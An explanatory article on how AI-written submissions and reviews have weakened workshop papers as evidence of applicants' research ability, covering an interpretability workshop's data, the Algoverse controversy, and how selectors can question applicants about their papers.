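A selector who hasn't read an applicant's workshop paper is relying on the reviewers to have read it properly. This was always risky, and AI-written papers have made it riskier. The best evidence comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, whose program chairs analysed the submissions and reviews from all three editions.

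### How one workshop grew

The workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. Interpretability is a young and popular subject, so submissions would have grown somewhat without AI tools, and the chairs don't estimate how much of the growth those tools caused. The share of papers with a single author also rose, from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Solo papers went from around 13 to around 190, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase in submissions between those years. The share of papers from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

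The chairs read hundreds of abstracts themselves. They are specialists in the subject, yet they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had five weeks between its submission deadline and its decisions. Before review began, its organizers ran two automated checks, one for abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and one for invented references. A chair then looked at every flagged paper. The organizers desk-rejected 59 papers, about 7% of the total, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabrication. The other 742 went to reviewers, who frequently complained about spending time on low-effort AI-generated work.

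The share of papers accepted is harder to determine. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, and the area chairs thought more papers than that were good enough, so the workshop accepted the extra ones as virtual posters. If authors filled all the in-person places, about 25% of submissions got one. The overall acceptance rate was higher. The figures in circulation for it disagree, possibly because some leave out the virtual posters, so none is safe to quote on a CV. An applicant can instead say whether the paper was a spotlight, an in-person poster or a virtual one.

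### What the text detector found

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to estimate how much of each paper a language model had written. They split each paper into chunks, scored each chunk and calculated the share that scored above 0.75. NeurIPS had used the same detector and thresholds on its 2026 position papers.

Pangram measures writing style, so it can't show who had the idea or ran the experiments. A careful researcher who asked a language model to improve their English could get a high score, while someone who left the whole project to an AI agent could get a low score by rewriting the text. Pangram also gave the chairs free use of its software and, because it sells AI detection, benefits from a study like this, though that is a minor concern compared with the limits of the method.

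In over 90% of the spotlight papers, the detector flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-generated. The flagged share was higher in each lower tier, and highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. Part of that pattern is circular, because the chairs had used Pangram to find candidates for desk rejection. The spotlight result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that reviewers and chairs could still pick out good work. Strong researchers may just be more inclined to write their own text, so the result doesn't show that writing by hand makes a paper better.

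The reviews are more worrying for anyone who relies on acceptance alone. In 2024 the detector classified nearly every review as human-written. By 2026 it flagged at least some of the text as AI-written in half the reviews, and all of the text in 17% of them. Reviews are short, so these scores are rougher than the scores for papers.

AI-written reviews also seem to give AI-written papers higher scores. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers with at least one AI-written and one human-written review, leaving out reviews the detector couldn't classify confidently. On average, the AI-written reviews scored the same papers 1.38 points higher. If one of a paper's three reviews is that much higher, the paper's average rises by 0.46 points, which could decide a borderline case. Differences between papers can't explain the gap, because the reviews compared are of the same papers, but differences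 between reviewers might. People who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more lenient anyway. The sample is also small and comes from one workshop.

Main-conference reviewers let careless work through too. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection, checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found invented citations in at least 53. Those 53 are only about 1% of the papers checked, but each had got past three or more reviewers.

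### The dispute over Algoverse

Mass submission can also be a business. Algoverse's *AI Research Program* is a 12-week online course with two meetings a week and about 5 to 10 hours of work. The company invites students to publish at "top AI conferences" such as NeurIPS. Its founder, Kevin Zhu, recently completed a computer science degree at Berkeley.

The Guardian reported on the program in December 2025, and Landymore's *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* summarises the main facts. Students, some still at high school, pay $3,325 each. Zhu claimed to have published 113 papers that year, many with students as co-authors, and 89 papers were on the NeurIPS schedule. Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu couldn't have contributed meaningfully to them all. Zhu would not say whether AI had written any of them, but said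 his teams sometimes used language models to copy-edit or clarify the writing.

Farid is surely right that nobody can do much work on a new paper every three days, but that criticism concerns Zhu's authorship and leaves open how much the students did. In October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced 60 NeurIPS papers by 230 students on what appears to be a copy of its website. If each student worked on one paper for the advertised hours, a paper took between 230 and 460 student hours, which is plausible for a short workshop paper. In the opening of the announcement, Algoverse calls NeurIPS the field's most prestigious conference but doesn't separate main-conference papers from workshop papers, so a parent or an admissions officer could easily assume the papers were in the main conference.

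The argument resumed in the comments on the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, where one reader called Algoverse "pay-to-play". Zhu replied that the tuition pays for mentoring and computing power, much like the fees for a master's degree. He argued that many students have no realistic way into a university laboratory, and said that at Berkeley he had seen the few research places go disproportionately to students from wealthy backgrounds. He said Algoverse offers substantial scholarships and has helped students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. He added that reviewers hold its papers to the same standard as everyone else's, and that its submissions are a "rounding error" in the growth of the field.

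Another commenter then counted Zhu as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers at one NeurIPS 2025 workshop, or 4.5%, and asked whether it was awkward to turn an acknowledged problem into a business. Both could be right about the numbers, because a program can produce a tiny share of all machine learning submissions and still a noticeable share of a single workshop's papers.

An applicant from a country with few AI laboratories shouldn't lose credit for paying for help. Reviewers hold papers from paid programs to the same standard as any others, but selectors are assessing the applicant. When a paid program or free fellowship supplies the topic, the mentor and the computing power, an acceptance is weaker evidence of what the student can do alone. Charging tuition also gives a program a commercial reason to get papers accepted whether or not the student learned much.

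Algoverse also runs an AI safety fellowship that is free to participants and funded by philanthropic organisations. The *Roadmap* recommends this fellowship, and its author shares some of the commenters' unease about the paid program. A CV that lists only "Algoverse" could refer to either, so applicants should specify which one they attended.

### How easy papers dilute the signal

Workshop papers can become a weaker signal even if strong applicants don't change their behavior. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and that 60 of those 100 have a workshop paper.

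| | 20% of the others have a paper | 40% of the others have a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a paper | 60 | 60 |
| Other applicants with a paper | 180 | 360 |
| Chance that someone with a paper is strong | 25% | 14% |
| Chance that someone without a paper is strong | 5% | 7% |

Strong applicants are three times as likely as the others to have a paper in the first case, but only one and a half times as likely in the second. Having a paper still raises an applicant's chance of being strong from 10% to 14% in the second case. But a selector who interviewed only people with papers would see six weak applicants for every strong one, up from three in the first case. In both cases, they would miss the same 40 strong applicants without papers.

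Workshops can't stop mass submissions from making the credential less informative just by keeping their acceptance rate steady. If twice as many weak papers come in and reviewers accept the same fraction of them, twice as many get through. To keep the credential as informative, reviewers would have to become stricter while each has more to read.

Some venues are trying to discourage mass submission. Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal where single-author papers increased 13-fold in a year, is introducing annual quotas. Someone who always writes alone may submit two papers a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Active reviewers may submit twice as many. ICLR publishes the authors' names on rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, and the interpretability chairs suggest that other venues do the same, so that people's reputations are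 at stake. When the chairs asked for permission to print the most AI-sounding abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused, which suggests that fear of embarrassment might well deter mass submission.

These measures should restrain a person who submits dozens of papers, but they would do much less about a hundred beginners who each submit one weak paper because somebody told them they needed a credential.

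### Does chasing papers get in the way of useful research?

A more basic objection is that even a genuine paper can be the wrong thing to work on, because a project that suits a workshop may do little to make AI safer.

A newcomer might want to know whether a model behaves worse when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. The natural first study looks only at behaviour and wouldn't suit an interpretability workshop, so the newcomer might add a hurried analysis of the model's internals or switch to a question that fits the call for papers. Most beginners can't yet tell which questions matter, so they may not lose much. The loss is greater for someone with a good question and a mentor who agrees that it is good.

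Wanting a paper also encourages people to overstate results. Say an author tries 20 versions of a lie detector for language models, none of which really works, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 64%. If the paper describes only that one, reviewers can't know about the other 19, and a team that relies on the detector is worse off than if the paper didn't exist. Workshops that welcome replications and follow-up experiments reduce the temptation, but a positive result still looks better on an application.

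Applying to programs also takes time. The mathematician who got into MATS for Autumn 2026 had applied to ten other streams and fellowships. At ten hours each, those applications would take 100 hours, or 30% to 50% of the time the BlueDot facilitator estimates for a whole fellowship project. A paper might shorten the search by getting someone accepted sooner, or it might just lead them to apply to more programs.

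The facilitator replies that ignoring publications leads to less impact in the long run, because good research requires skilled colleagues and it is hard to join them without career capital.

Some made-up numbers show what this reply depends on. Suppose a newcomer's first project does 1 unit of good if they pick the most important question and half a unit if they pick the most publishable one. Over the next few years, they would do 10 units of good with strong colleagues and 3 without. The publishable project then does more good overall if it raises their chance of joining those colleagues by more than about 7 percentage points, which doesn't sound very demanding. At that threshold, the expected gain is 7% of the extra 7 units, or roughly the half unit they gave up.

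But places are limited, so the newcomer takes one that someone else would have had. If that person would have done 9 units of good with the place and 3 without it, 6 units are lost when they miss out. The newcomer adds 7, for a net gain of 1 unit, so the paper would have to raise the newcomer's chance of getting a place by 50 percentage points to make up for the half unit.

So the career-capital argument is much better as career advice than as an argument about impact, unless the paper helps a program choose a distinctly better researcher or persuades it to take one more person. Programs seem unlikely to take an extra person in the short run because supervisors are scarce.

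The argument also gets weaker with each additional workshop paper. If the first one or two conference papers help a career most, as Nanda thinks, the value of further workshop papers presumably falls at least as fast. A researcher who is on their fifth workshop paper and still putting off the important questions should probably start on them now.

### Telling real work from a bare acceptance

A selector can recover a lot of the lost information by asking applicants about their papers. In the second column of the table above, 420 applicants have a paper and 60 of them are strong. If a short conversation lets through 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the rest, 48 strong applicants and 72 others remain, which raises the share who are strong from 14% to 40%. Ten minutes with each of the 420 would take 70 hours, so this makes sense only for a shortlist.

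The interpretability chairs suggest that authors should know what is in their paper and be able to defend it, and selectors can apply the same standard. They can let the applicant choose a figure, then ask how they got the numbers in it and what result would have made them abandon the claim. Someone who did the work can usually also describe a failed experiment, which the paper may not mention. For a team paper, the selector should ask what the applicant did that nobody else on the team could have done, and for a solo paper, which decisions the applicant made and which they left to an AI agent. These questions work better live, because a language model can write a convincing answer on a form.

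A high score from an AI detector is a poor reason to reject an applicant, especially one writing in their second language, but it is reasonable to ask them about it.

Applicants can make all this easier by adding a sentence under the CV entry that states what they did. Once anonymous review is over, they can link to the code with its full commit history, which shows weeks of attempts and corrections better than a clean copy uploaded on the last day. They can also share the reviews and explain what they changed in response. If a reviewer found a real flaw and the applicant ran another experiment to address it, a reader can learn more about the applicant's research from that than from the acceptance.

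A selector who has only two minutes can look up three of the paper's references and see whether they exist.
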